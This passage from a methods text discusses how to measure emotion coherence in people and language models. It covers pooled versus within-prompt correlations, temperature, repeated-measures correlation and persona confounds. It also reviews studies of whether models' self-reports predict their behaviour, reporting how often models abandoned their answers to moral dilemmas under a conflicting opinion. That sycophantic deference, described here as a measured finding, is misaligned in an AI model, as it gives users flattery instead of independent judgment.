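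A persona description that shifts both a model's emotion ratings and its text can by itself make the two agree. Suppose half the prompts tell a model to play a happy character and half a sad one. The happy characters average 8 on both rating and text, the sad ones average 2 on both, and each measure has random noise with a variance of 1. The noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the correlation within each group is zero. Across both groups together, the instruction adds 9 to each variance and to the covariance, so the correlation is 9/(9 + 1) = .9.

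This correlation of .9 shows that the model applied one instruction to both tasks, which it might have failed to do, but not that anything else connects the rating to the text. A researcher looking for such a connection should correlate the two among characters with the same emotional instruction, or leave emotion out of the descriptions and let it arise from what happens to the character.

### When self-reports predicted behaviour

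*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested how much this kind of shared context matters. It covered 11 models from eight developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, ranging from small ones such as Phi-4 and GPT-4o mini to Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers compared a Big Five questionnaire with one based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people act on intentions shaped by their attitude, social pressure and how much control they think they have. The second questionnaire asks about a particular behaviour, such as flipping cards in a game, whereas a Big Five item might ask whether the respondent is generally cautious.

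There were four tasks.

- In the card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing gains against losses.
- In the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma, read a conflicting opinion and answered again. The researchers counted how often it changed its answer.
- In the honesty task, it answered factual questions, gave its confidence and later gave its confidence again.
- In the implicit bias task, it paired social groups with words, which showed how far its associations followed stereotypes.

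Each planned-behaviour questionnaire also named a policy. For the card game, the policy was either avoiding losses or seeking gains, and for sycophancy it was either judging independently or deferring when uncertain. The researchers scored how well the model's behaviour fitted the policy it had just been asked about, though they never told the model to follow that policy.

In the same-session condition, the model completed the questionnaire and then the task in one conversation. In the separate-session condition, it did the task in a new conversation that kept the system prompt and sampling settings but left out the questionnaire. A third analysis, the policy contrast, used matched pairs of runs that differed only in the policy. It correlated the difference in self-report within each pair with the difference in behaviour, across 297 pairs. Subtracting within pairs removes a model's general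 tendency to choose high or low numbers.

| Task and self-report | Same session | Separate sessions | Separate sessions with personas | Policy contrast, same session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, attitude | .67 | .53 | .38 | −.37 |
| Sycophancy, intention | .47 | −.07 | .09 | −.02 |
| Card game, intention | .22 | .12 | .10 | .46 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 | .16 |

Leaving out implicit bias, the average same-session correlation was .40. Correlations for the Big Five were much lower, with none above .07 on the same three tasks and only 3 significant results out of 88. The researchers describe .40 as human-level because studies of people find correlations of about .25 to .50 between intention and behaviour. But those human figures mostly compare people with one another, while the .40 describes changes within single models. Fisher and colleagues' results show that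 these two kinds of correlation can differ even in the same people.

The sycophancy result depended on having the questionnaire in the model's context. The models almost never changed their answers after questions about judging independently, but they changed them 43% of the time after questions about deferring and 55% of the time with no questionnaire. Self-reports stayed fairly similar across sessions, with a correlation of .59, but the correlation for behaviour was −.02. In three models, including Qwen3 235B, the behaviour nearly reversed.

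The correlation for honesty mostly persisted after the separation. The card game's weak correlation fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. Only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (.75 to .65) and LLaMA 3.3 70B (.38 to .66), kept a clearly positive average correlation across sessions. Qwen3 235B's average fell from .72 to −.14.

The researchers interpret the negative correlation for implicit bias as a real inversion, in which the models that most strongly intend to be unbiased give the most stereotyped answers. They compare these models to people who try to suppress a prejudice and fail. But the scoring could produce a negative correlation even if intentions had no effect on behaviour. Suppose a model rates its intention to be unbiased at 7 and its intention to go with its intuition at 3, then gives the same stereotyped answers in both cases. Those answers might score 0.1 for fit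 with the first policy and 0.9 for fit with the second. The higher intention then goes with the lower score, so the correlation is −1 although the behaviour never changed. Stereotyping hardly changed between sessions, with a correlation of .98. The inversion disappeared in the policy contrast, which used the raw bias scores.

The honesty correlation is open to a similar doubt. In the same-session plots for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the points form two clusters, one for each policy, much like the happy and sad characters. If models always prefer one honesty policy and always score better on it, the correlation will persist across sessions even if there is no finer link between attitude and behaviour. The policy contrast cannot settle this for honesty, because its two policies (matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence stable) are not opposites. Differences between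 models do not explain why the correlation persists, although an appendix to the study says they do. Correlations within each model exclude those differences, and the slope between models was small and not significant.

Only the card game showed a smooth trend within each policy, and its correlation grew to .46 in the policy contrast. This is the best evidence in the study that self-report and behaviour can vary together in a graded way. However, the 297 pairs come from all the models, so some of the .46 may arise because models that respond more strongly to a policy change more on both measures.

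### What the personas changed

The study then replaced the different sampling settings with 30 short character descriptions, chosen to be as unlike each other as possible. These made self-reports more consistent. Openness scores from two separate sessions correlated at .01 when only the settings varied and at .61 when the character did. The characters did not restore the correlation between self-reports and behaviour, which reached only .09 for sycophancy and fell to .38 for honesty. No model that had lacked a positive correlation gained a clear one, and the two models that had kept a clear one now had weaker ones, .40 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and .50 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Each of these correlations still includes both policies for every character, so it is not purely a correlation between personas.

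Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, had already found a gap between models' self-reports and their behavior. They gave twelve models, including four LLaMA and four Qwen models, a Big Five questionnaire and a self-control questionnaire, then ran much the same tasks in separate sessions. About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of these went in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B had the highest share of associations in the expected direction, at 82%.

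These percentages measure resemblance to people, not coherence. A model whose reports predicted its behaviour perfectly, but in an unexpected direction, would score zero. The expected directions also come from comparisons between people, while Han and colleagues estimated each association within one model, across prompts and sampling settings. This difference may explain some of the mismatch.

Their persona experiment is harder to explain away. They told models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and tested how well questionnaire answers or behaviour predicted whether a model had received the instruction. Self-reported agreeableness predicted this strongly, with standardised coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4, while the coefficients for sycophantic behaviour ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. Telling models to be self-controlled likewise raised their self-reported self-control but had no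 reliable effect on their risk-taking.

Together, the two studies suggest that the earlier gap came partly from using questions about broad traits to predict specific choices. More specific questions helped a good deal within a conversation but did not produce a general link that held outside it.

### From traits to emotions

Both studies concern dispositions, or how someone tends to behave across many occasions. An emotion is a temporary response to something, so we can infer little from the correlations about how well a model's happiness rating should match its text. The tasks also lack close emotional equivalents. An instruction to be happy directly affects the tone of a reply, whereas an instruction to be agreeable has to influence a choice about a moral dilemma. Ratings and text may therefore match much more closely for happy personas than the corresponding measures did for agreeable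 ones, simply because the persona description already covers both.

The advice to ask specific questions does carry over to language models. A researcher who scores happiness in a reply should ask the model about happiness in that conversation, rather than whether it is generally cheerful.

The warning about asking for a rating first also applies to models. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions no task or policy, changed what models did next. They turned over an average of 13.2 cards after the questionnaire and 8.9 without it, and they changed their answers to the moral dilemmas 17% of the time after it and 55% without it. A question about sadness could alter the next reply in the same way, and the rating would then agree with the text partly because giving the rating had influenced the text.

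Collecting the rating and the text in separate sessions would not work here, because both measures need to follow the same emotion-causing events. We would not expect Anna's sadness during one film to match her face during another. Similarly, a low correlation between a rating in one conversation and the text of an unrelated one would not count against emotion coherence. Martorell and Bianchi took the rating on a branch of the conversation, which keeps the shared events and prevents the rating from influencing the text.

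A between-persona study of emotion could combine these precautions. A researcher would describe thirty characters without emotion words, put each through the same twenty situations, and take every rating on a branch. Averaging over the situations would give each character one rating, one probe score and one text score. Correlating these averages across characters would show whether those who report more sadness also express more. The correlation would still describe thirty roles played by one model. To find out whether any one character's reported and expressed sadness rise together, the researcher would need to compare that character's scores across the twenty situations.

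## Correlations across trials: different prompts and repeated samples

Comparing one character's reported and expressed sadness across twenty situations is a cross-trial design. Each subject meets many stimuli, and the researcher measures each component once per stimulus. Suppose Anna watches ten films and rates her sadness after each, and a camera gives one average score for her expression during each. Her coherence is the correlation across the ten pairs of scores. As before, a habit of picking high numbers does not affect the result. Mauss and colleagues add that comparing people in effect requires participants to rate their feelings relative to other people's, which is hard to do. Here Anna's ratings only need to be consistent with one another.

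### Surprise, films and pictures

Reisenzein (2000), in *Exploring the Strength of Association between the Components of Emotion Syndromes*, used a computerised quiz to surprise the same people repeatedly. He measured how unexpected they found each solution, how surprised they felt, how much they slowed down in responding to a second task, and whether their faces showed surprise. Within individuals, all four measures correlated positively, but only unexpectedness and felt surprise correlated strongly. Those two measures are also the most similar, since both concern what the person thought about the solution.

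A later review, *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013), gives the average correlation between felt surprise and facial expression as .46. The facial score was the sum of three movements (raised eyebrows, widened eyes and an open mouth), and at most 34% of participants showed any of them in response to an unexpected solution. The correlation therefore means that participants' faces tended to show more surprise on the trials where they felt more of it, not that surprised people usually look surprised. Overall coherence did not increase with the intensity of the surprise, although the strongest latent view implies that it should.

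Correlations vary a good deal with the stimulus. In the studies that Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed, people's ratings of jokes and cartoons correlated .56 to .71 with how much they smiled. In other work they cite, the correlation between pleasantness and activity in the smiling muscle was about .30 for pictures, .20 for sounds and .10 for words. A figure from people watching films or hearing jokes is therefore a doubtful benchmark for a language model reading a short prompt.

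Rattel, Mauss and colleagues used longer stimuli in *Sex Differences in Emotional Concordance*. They showed 44 students 15 film clips of about two minutes each, three for each of five themes: threat, loss, achievement, recreation and a neutral topic. After each clip, the students rated how pleasant and how aroused they had felt. The researchers averaged heart rate, sweating, breathing, facial muscle activity and other signals over the clip. For each student, they computed a Spearman correlation between each pair of measures across the 15 clips. This version of r uses ranks instead of raw values, so it doesn't matter if the step from 6 to 7 on a rating scale is larger than the step from 5 to 6.

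Arousal ratings were most closely related to physiology and pleasantness ratings to the facial muscles, and women had higher coherence than men on almost every pair of measures. Some individual correlations reached .9, but that value needs some caution. Two ratings and seven other measures give 14 pairs per student, or 616 correlations in all, each from only 15 points. Even if every true correlation were zero, the largest would probably be about .7, so a typical student's correlation is better evidence than the highest one.

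The clips came in random order, which avoids the problem that neighbouring readings in a continuous recording resemble each other. A language model researcher gets the same benefit by starting a new conversation for each prompt.

Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, showed 51 people 56 emotional pictures for six seconds each. After each picture, participants rated how pleasant they had felt and how strong their reaction was. Their pupils widened more on trials they rated as more arousing (slope 0.36, standard error 0.05). Their heart rate slowed on trials they rated as more arousing (slope −0.28) or less pleasant (slope 0.29). The slope for arousal and sweating was only 0.02, but slopes depend on the units of measurement, so this doesn't show that sweating was the least coherent. Cuve and colleagues describe all the relationships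 as modest, with large differences between individuals.

The three bodily signals did not correlate well with each other either. Pupil size and sweating did not predict each other from trial to trial, although both were related to arousal ratings. Across all the measures, the researchers found one pattern that ratings and bodily signals shared and a second that was almost entirely bodily. They compare the second to the orienting response, the body's reaction to anything new or important. Part of a probe score can likewise be unrelated to emotion, as the peaks on contractions and citation marks suggested.

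### Combining trials from several people

With 51 people and 56 pictures there are 2,856 pairs of values, but they are not independent, because each person contributes 56 of them. According to *Repeated Measures Correlation*, analysing such data as if the pairs were independent is common and often gives wrong results. Averaging each person's data first can also mislead, according to the paper, as it did for persons A, B and C.

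Repeated-measures correlation keeps all the trials and removes each person's average from them. Let xᵢⱼ and yᵢⱼ be the two components for person i on trial j, and let x̄ᵢ and ȳᵢ be that person's averages. Then

r_rm = Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)(yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ) / √[Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)² × Σ(yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)²]

where each sum runs over all people and all trials. For persons A, B and C, each person contributes 2 to the numerator and 2 to each sum of squares, so r_rm is 6/√(6 × 6) = 1. The ordinary correlation over the same nine pairs was −0.8.

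The formula for r_rm assumes that everyone has the same slope. If half the participants had a correlation of .6 and the other half −.6, r_rm could be close to zero even though no individual's correlation was, so the individual correlations are worth reporting too. Cuve and colleagues found a milder case of this: arousal and pupil size were more closely linked when most people felt positive, but for some the link was closer when they felt negative.

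A mixed model can allow for such differences, and for differences between stimuli:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + sᵢ + pⱼ + (β₁ + bᵢ)xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here β₁ is the average slope, sᵢ is person i's general level, bᵢ is how far their slope differs from the average, pⱼ is the effect of stimulus j on everyone, and eᵢⱼ is noise. Statisticians call s, b and p random effects, because the model treats the people and stimuli as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Without b and p, the model is close to repeated-measures correlation. *The type of suture material affects transverse aortic constriction-induced heart failure development*, a mouse study that uses the method, notes that the two typically give very similar slopes.

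Cuve and colleagues included random effects for both participants and pictures. They needed the picture effect because some pictures change everyone's pupils for reasons unrelated to emotion. Bright pictures, for example, made pupils shrink strongly, so the researchers also adjusted for brightness directly. Without the picture effect, a study could report a very precise slope that depended on a few unusual pictures. The same risk exists with prompts, for example if two of ten are much longer than the rest and length affects the probe score.

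If the researcher first subtracts each person's average from x, differences between people don't influence the estimate from either formula. This step is easy to forget in the mixed model, and leaving it out lets those differences influence β₁.

### Two correlations from one language model

A study of people has one trial for each person and film, but a language model can repeat a trial exactly. If the model is the subject, its trials can therefore vary across different prompts or across repeated samples of the same prompt, and each kind of variation gives its own correlation.

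The correlation over prompts is calculated from each prompt's averages. A researcher might write 40 prompts about events ranging from a bereavement to a wedding, sample 25 completions of each, and average the ratings and text scores for each prompt. A high correlation means that prompts that lead to happier ratings also tend to lead to happier text.

The correlation over samples uses different completions of one prompt. The model might answer a message about a redundancy with sympathy in one completion and brisk encouragement in another. A high correlation means the model's rating is higher after happier completions. The rating has to come after the completion, for example on a branch, because ratings and probe scores taken before the first sampled word are the same for every completion.

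Pooling all thousand completions mixes the two. To see how, let xₚₖ and yₚₖ be the rating and the text score for completion k of prompt p. Let x̄ₚ be the average rating for prompt p, and x̄ the average over everything. Each rating's distance from the overall average has two parts:

xₚₖ − x̄ = (x̄ₚ − x̄) + (xₚₖ − x̄ₚ)

The text score splits in the same way. The covariance is the average product of the two distances, so multiplying the two splits gives four products. One of them is (x̄ₚ − x̄)(yₚₖ − ȳₚ). Within a prompt, its first factor is constant and its second factor averages zero, so this product averages zero too. The same is true with x and y swapped. Two products remain, and with the same number of completions for every prompt,

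total covariance = covariance of the prompt averages + average covariance within prompts

Each variance splits in the same way, since a variance is the covariance of a measure with itself.

Suppose that both components have a standard deviation of 2 between prompts and correlate .9 there. Within each prompt, both have a standard deviation of 1 and they are unrelated. The covariance between prompts is .9 × 2 × 2 = 3.6 and the covariance within prompts is 0. Each total variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so the pooled correlation is 3.6/5 = .72. For any given prompt, knowing that one completion was happier than another would not help predict which had the higher rating, even though a reader might take the pooled correlation as fairly strong evidence that the model's ratings follow its text. Randomly shuffling the ratings among completions of the same prompt would leave the expected correlation at .72.

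If the correlations are reversed, to 0 between prompts and .9 within them, the covariance is 0.9 and the pooled correlation is .9/5 = .18. The pooled correlation is lower because most of the variation in this example lies between prompts. Neither .72 nor .18 matches the correlation between prompts or within them.

Researchers can compute the correlation over samples with an existing formula, repeated-measures correlation, by putting prompts in the place of people. They subtract each prompt's averages before correlating. This gives 0 in the first example and .9 in the reversed one.

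A mixed model with a random effect for each prompt can give a slope near zero even when text and rating are strongly related across prompts. In the first example, the slope of text on rating is .9 between prompts and 0 within them. If a researcher has 50 completions of each of many prompts and fits a single slope, the prompt effect accounts for nearly all the differences between prompts, and the estimated slope is about 0.02. An ordinary regression on the same data gives 0.72. To recover both the between-prompt and within-prompt slopes, the researcher can use the regression that separated differences between models from changes inside them, with prompts in place of models. The same issue arises in studies of people. Cuve and colleagues gave each picture its own effect, so their slope of 0.36 reflects some combination of differences between pictures and differences between reactions to the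 same picture.

The two correlations also support different conclusions. A high correlation over prompts can come entirely from the situation, S in the algebra of the first section. A correlation over samples rules this out because the prompt is held constant. But a model that rates itself after writing a gloomy reply has that reply in its context, so it may simply be judging the mood of the text, as it could with a reply that someone else wrote. Any nonzero correlation over samples must arise through the sampled words.

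### How the choice of prompts changes the result

A researcher can raise or lower the correlation considerably by choosing different prompts. In the example, suppose the rating affects the text score with a slope of .9 between prompts, and the prompt-level noise has a variance of 0.76. These values give the correlation of .9 used above. The table varies only the spread of the prompts' average ratings, keeping the slope, the noise and the variation within prompts the same.

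| Spread of the prompts' average ratings (standard deviation) | Correlation over prompts | Correlation over samples | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildly pleasant to mildly unpleasant) | .72 | 0 | .40 |
| 2 | .90 | 0 | .72 |
| 4 (weddings and funerals) | .97 | 0 | .91 |

The model is the same in all three rows. Someone who tests only extreme prompts will report a pooled correlation of .91, and someone who tests everyday requests will report .40. Statisticians call the loss of correlation in the top row "range restriction." The slope is .9 in every row, so it helps to report slopes and standard deviations along with correlations.

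This problem arises in human studies too. Rattel and colleagues considered whether men's coherence might be lower partly because their ratings varied less from film to film, which would limit how far those ratings could correlate with anything. In *Emotional valence sensing using a wearable facial EMG device*, Sato, Murata and colleagues (2021) recorded facial muscle activity second by second. Slopes between pleasantness and muscle activity ranged in size from 0.15 to 0.21 during films chosen to run from very unpleasant to very pleasant, but were only 0.03 during a bowling video game. Sato, Murata and colleagues suggest that the game's weaker emotions may explain the difference. The players were also swinging their arms, so a narrower range of emotion may not be the only cause.

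No set of prompts is neutral. A sample of real user messages would show the model's coherence in ordinary use, but most would probably contain little emotion. Prompts that cover the emotional range evenly are better for comparing two models, as long as both models get the same ones. Even then, one model may give a wider range of ratings than the other and have a higher correlation for that reason.

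### Temperature and averaging

The sampling temperature affects how much the completions of one prompt differ. The network gives each possible next token a score called a logit, z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature.

Suppose a reply can open cheerfully or apologetically, and the cheerful opening's logit is higher by 2. Cheerful openings lead to a happiness of 8 on both the rating and the text score, and apologetic ones to 2. Each measure also has noise with a variance of 1, unrelated to the noise in the other.

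| Temperature | Probability of a cheerful opening | Average happiness | Correlation over samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | .98 | 7.9 | .39 |
| 1 | .88 | 7.3 | .79 |
| 2 | .73 | 6.4 | .88 |

A higher temperature raises the correlation over samples here because the two openings become more equally common. At a temperature of 0 every completion would be the same, apart from rounding differences, so this correlation would be undefined. Temperature also changes the average, so it can alter the correlation over prompts.

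A higher temperature can instead lower the pooled correlation. In the earlier example, where ratings and text are unrelated within a prompt, if a higher temperature doubled the standard deviation within prompts from 1 to 2 and left the prompt averages unchanged, the pooled correlation would fall from .72 to 3.6/8 = .45. So two researchers could report quite different results for the same model and prompts simply because they used different temperatures. At very high temperatures, the model also starts to produce nonsense, and neither its ratings nor a judge's scores mean much.

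Sampling the rating digit at a high temperature adds variation that is unrelated to the text, which lowers both the pooled correlation and the correlation over samples. A researcher can avoid some of this noise by using the probability-weighted average of the digits at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature produced the reply.

Averaging each prompt's samples before computing the correlation removes most of the variation within prompts. With n completions per prompt, the covariance of the averages is the true covariance between prompts plus 1/n of the covariance within them, and the same is true of the variances. In the example, the correlation rises from .72 with one completion per prompt to 3.6/4.2 = .86 with five and 3.6/4.04 = .89 with 25. As n grows, it approaches .9, the correlation over prompts.

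Averaging over completions is useful if the researcher wants the correlation across prompts, but it can hide the relationship within prompts. Suppose ratings and text had a correlation of −.5 within each prompt, so that the model rated itself lower after its happier replies. The pooled correlation would be (3.6 − 0.5)/5 = .62. After averaging over 25 completions, it would be .89, almost the same as with no relationship within prompts. *rmcorrShiny*, which presents software for repeated-measures correlation, notes more generally that combining data in this way can obscure meaningful patterns and tends to reduce statistical power.

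Similarly, when Cuve and colleagues averaged over human participants, leaving one set of values per picture, the difference between ratings and bodily responses became smaller. They suggest that individual differences are one reason coherence is lower without averaging. The averages may describe the typical response to a picture better than they describe any individual's response.

Extra completions also make only the correlation over samples more precise, not the correlation over prompts. With 40 prompts and 25 completions of each, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0 over samples runs from about −.06 to .06. The interval for a correlation of .5 over prompts runs from about .22 to .70, because there are only 40 prompts.

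### Preferences among 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design, with preferences in place of emotion ratings. They wrote 64 activities in eight categories, some helpful or social and others tedious or harmful. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, which took 4,032 questions. For each question, they compared the logits of "A" and "B" and recorded the answer with the higher logit, without sampling.

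From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, using the method that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. In a separate prompt they asked how the model would feel about each activity, and measured probe scores on the words describing the activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" score correlated .71 with preference, and the "hostile" score correlated −.74.

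The correlations between Elo scores and probe scores are over prompts. Each activity has one Elo score and one probe score per emotion, and neither involves sampled text, so there is no variation across samples to correlate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model would prefer an activity more in samples where it described that activity more warmly.

In a replication, *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) estimates the same kind of correlation in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Across the same 64 activities, preference correlated .70 with "content" and −.71 with "hostile". The correlation was above .3 or below −.3 for 139 of the 171 emotions. These 139 results are not independent evidence, because similar emotions have similar directions. In Claude, for example, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions differed mainly by whether the emotion was pleasant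 or unpleasant.

Treating the 64 activities as independent gives a 95% interval of about .56 to .81 for the correlation of .71. But the activities fall into eight categories of eight, and in Llama the average Elo score ranged from 621 for misaligned activities to 1310 for those involving curiosity about itself. The unsafe, aversive and misaligned categories had the lowest averages, and simply labelling those three "bad" and the other five "good" gives a correlation of .93 with the category averages. A probe that did little more than recognise unpleasant or harmful requests could therefore produce a high correlation in this experiment. Subtracting each category's average and correlating what remains would test whether the probe also predicts preferences within categories, such as among the eight helpful activities.

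It is also unclear whose emotion the probe measures, because the researchers took the scores on words in the user's message. The "hostile" score might be high for the fraud activity because defrauding someone is a hostile act, which implies nothing about how the assistant would respond to being asked. The correlation would then show that Claude prefers not to do things it represents as hostile.

Hong reports that Llama's Elo scores covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, although the correlations were nearly the same. That figure comes from comparing Llama's category averages with Claude's individual activities. In the plots of individual activities, the scales run from about 400 to 1600 for Llama and 500 to 3000 for Claude, so the difference is closer to a factor of two. The ranges also depend on settings for the Elo calculation, which Hong had to choose because the original study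 did not give them. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves r unchanged, so this is not the range restriction described above. The correlation falls only when the real differences shrink and the noise does not.

Both studies then used steering to test whether the emotion directions affect preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues added a direction to the activations on the words for 32 of the activities and left the other 32 alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of this effect correlated .85 with the original correlation between probe score and preference. This .85 is a correlation across emotions, not across prompts or samples. Steering is better evidence than the .71 correlation that the directions influence preferences, but it doesn't establish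 how they do so, since adding "hostile" to the words for an activity might make the activity itself seem more hostile.

In Llama, the steering effects were tiny and mostly in the wrong direction. "Content" lowered the average score of the steered activities by 4.6 points, and "hostile" raised it by 0.7. Across 35 emotions, the correlation was −.96, and only 3 changed preferences in the expected direction. Hong steered at a single layer, while the original experiment used several, which may explain some of the difference in effect size.

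Hong attributes the reversal to the mix of activities. In this account, steering with a positive emotion made Llama favour helpful and engaging activities slightly more, but reject harmful and unpleasant ones much more strongly. Twelve of the 32 steered activities were harmful or unpleasant, so the average fell. An earlier, smaller trial with the same model used only four of the eight categories, leaving out the misaligned and unsafe ones, and the effects of all ten emotions had the expected sign. "Grateful" raised the average by 0.5 points in that trial and lowered it by 4.5 in the full one, although the emotion directions in the two trials were very similar.

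## Second-by-second correlations in people watching films

Averages over a whole film clip can hide the timing of a viewer's responses. If a viewer laughs during the first minute and feels amused only during the second, both averages may be high even though the two never coincided. Mauss, Levenson and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2005 study by recording 59 women continuously through a five-minute film with an amusing scene, a sad scene and then another amusing scene.

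The women were students with an average age of 19. They turned a dial to show how amused they felt from moment to moment and, on another viewing, how sad they felt. Women who watched without a dial reacted similarly, so using it probably didn't disturb the emotion much. Trained coders turned similar dials to rate how amused or sad each woman looked.

The researchers also recorded two bodily responses, skin conductance and cardiovascular activation. Skin conductance rises as the sweat glands become more active. Cardiovascular activation combined heart rate, the strength of the pulse in the finger, and the time each pulse took to reach the finger and the ear. The researchers reversed all of these measures except heart rate so that a higher score always meant more activation.

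### From two recordings to one correlation

The researchers averaged each measure within each second, which gave about 300 values per woman. They then replaced each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, because sharp jumps from one second to the next are mostly noise.

Some bodily responses are slow, so correlating values from the same second can miss a real connection. Suppose a person's feeling over eight seconds is 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their sweating is 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0. The sweating copies the feeling perfectly, two seconds late, but the ordinary correlation is −.33. If we instead pair each second of feeling with the sweating two seconds later, the correlation is +1. The cross-correlation does this for any lag k:

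r(k) = the correlation of xₜ with yₜ₊ₖ

Here x is experience and y is the other measure, and y follows x when k is positive and precedes it when k is negative. The researchers set k to every whole second from −10 to +10, so each woman had 21 correlations for each pair of measures. In their 2024 review, Mauss and colleagues defend this window by citing some theorists' view that emotional episodes typically last one to ten seconds, and by noting that skin conductance responds slowly.

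The researcher then has to reduce the woman's 21 correlations to a single coherence score. Suppose they range from −.35 to .30 and average .02. Her score would be .02 using the average, .30 using the most positive value, and −.35 using the most negative. Using the value furthest from zero, it would be −.35, or .35 if the researcher drops the sign.

Mauss and colleagues reject averaging the correlations across lags because this dilutes a quick response that lines up at only a few lags. They generally advise against taking the most positive or most negative correlation because either choice assumes a direction in advance. That leaves the correlation furthest from zero, with or without its sign, and the 2005 study kept the sign.

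The last step is to average over the women. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so high ones bunch together near the limit. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale there:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

Fisher's z transformation turns correlations of .3, .6 and .9 into 0.31, 0.69 and 1.47, which average 0.82. Converting that average back to a correlation gives .68, compared with a plain average of .60. Very high correlations therefore count for more than they would in a plain average.

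### Faces followed feelings more closely than bodies did

The table gives the average cross-correlation with experience, and in brackets the standard deviation between women.

| Emotion | Behaviour | Skin conductance | Cardiovascular activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | .73 (.38) | .51 (.38) | .22 (.38) |
| Sadness | .74 (.38) | −.39 (.61) | .00 (.46) |

The high correlations with behaviour may be partly due to the method of measurement. People rated both experience and behaviour by turning dials as they watched a film or a face, whereas sensors recorded the bodily signals. A coder can also take in the whole face, while an electrode measures only one muscle.

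The women sweated more as they felt more amused and less as they felt sadder. Both correlations could come from one pattern, more sweating in the two amusing scenes than in the sad one, because amusement was presumably low while sadness was high. Zerwas and colleagues (2023) later used a film with the same sequence of scenes and a single dial from negative to positive. Pleasantness correlated .41 with skin conductance, as we would expect if there is only one pattern.

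The correlation of .00 for sadness doesn't rule out a cardiovascular response. Mauss and colleagues warn that the parts of a composite score can move in opposite directions and cancel out, so they prefer individual measures. The standard deviation of .46 also means that some women had sizeable positive correlations and others had sizeable negative ones.

For amusement, women with higher coherence also had more intense feelings and expressions, as the strongest latent view predicts, but this did not happen for sadness. The result for amusement may simply reflect more varied ratings. When a woman moves the dial through its whole range, the added variation can raise the correlation, just as including both weddings and funerals in a set of prompts can. Lohani and colleagues (2018) showed a sad film to 60 younger and 60 older adults and found no relation between coherence and the peak intensity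 of the feeling.

In the review, Mauss and colleagues dropped the signs of each study's correlations before averaging them, so the −.39 counted as +.39. This gives an average correlation of .29 between experience and physiology for the 2005 study, compared with .09 if the signs are kept. An average near .3 may therefore describe how strongly feelings and bodily responses are related, in either direction, but it doesn't mean that bodily activation generally rises with feeling.

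### Later films and a stressful speech

In Zerwas and colleagues' study of 160 women with an average age of 47, coherence between experience and behaviour averaged .49, lower than in 2005, with individual values from −.72 to .92. An earlier study by Mauss and colleagues, of 125 students watching an amusing clip, found an average of .68. The average therefore varies a good deal between samples, even with similar films and the same way of choosing the lag.

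Zerwas and colleagues also had participants give a stressful speech, during which the correlation between experience and behaviour was only .17. People have more reason to control their faces when speaking to an audience than when watching a film. In a study by Butler and colleagues (2014), strangers discussed an upsetting film, and experience correlated with positive and negative behaviour at about .13 in absolute value. These results suggest that we should not expect correlations from films to carry over to social situations.

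During the speech, the average correlation between skin conductance and experience was −.01, but individual correlations ranged from −.95 to .99, with a standard deviation of .61. Values spread evenly between −1 and +1 would have a standard deviation of .58. Two slowly drifting recordings can produce correlations like these even when they are unrelated. It may also be that some people's skin conductance follows their feelings almost perfectly, while other people's moves in the opposite direction.

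Sze and colleagues (2010) measured the time between heartbeats while 63 adults watched amusing, disgusting, sad and disturbing clips. The average correlation between this interval and felt pleasantness was .33. People trained in meditation had the highest correlations, followed by dancers and then people with neither kind of training. Brown and colleagues (2020) used the same participants and a composite of eight bodily measures, and found an average correlation of .37. The lowest correlation for any participant was .17, and people with higher correlations reported somewhat greater well-being.

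Sze, Brown, Lohani and their colleagues all dropped the sign of the largest correlation, so nobody in these studies could score below zero. Otherwise, it would be surprising for all 63 people to have positive coherence, given how widely people vary in the other studies.

### A positive number from unrelated recordings

If a person's feelings and heart rate are unrelated, the correlation at any one lag will still be slightly positive or negative by chance. Over many people these correlations average out to zero, but their absolute values average more than zero, since .2 and −.2 both become .2. Picking the largest of 21 absolute values raises the average further.

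In a real example, Saito and colleagues (2023) showed five films to 56 Japanese adults. Mauss and colleagues list the correlations between felt arousal and skin conductance scored both ways.

| Film | Sign kept | Sign dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −.07 | .62 |
| Sadness | −.08 | .58 |
| Neutral | .14 | .60 |
| Contentment | .20 | .51 |
| Amusement | .00 | .44 |

The high values in the last column are weak evidence that arousal and sweating cohere strongly, because the neutral film has the second-highest value and the average is close to zero for most films when the signs are kept. In theory, a large positive relation in half of the viewers and a large negative one in the other half could also produce these figures. But it isn't clear why a neutral film would have that effect, so chance is the simpler explanation for much of the .60.

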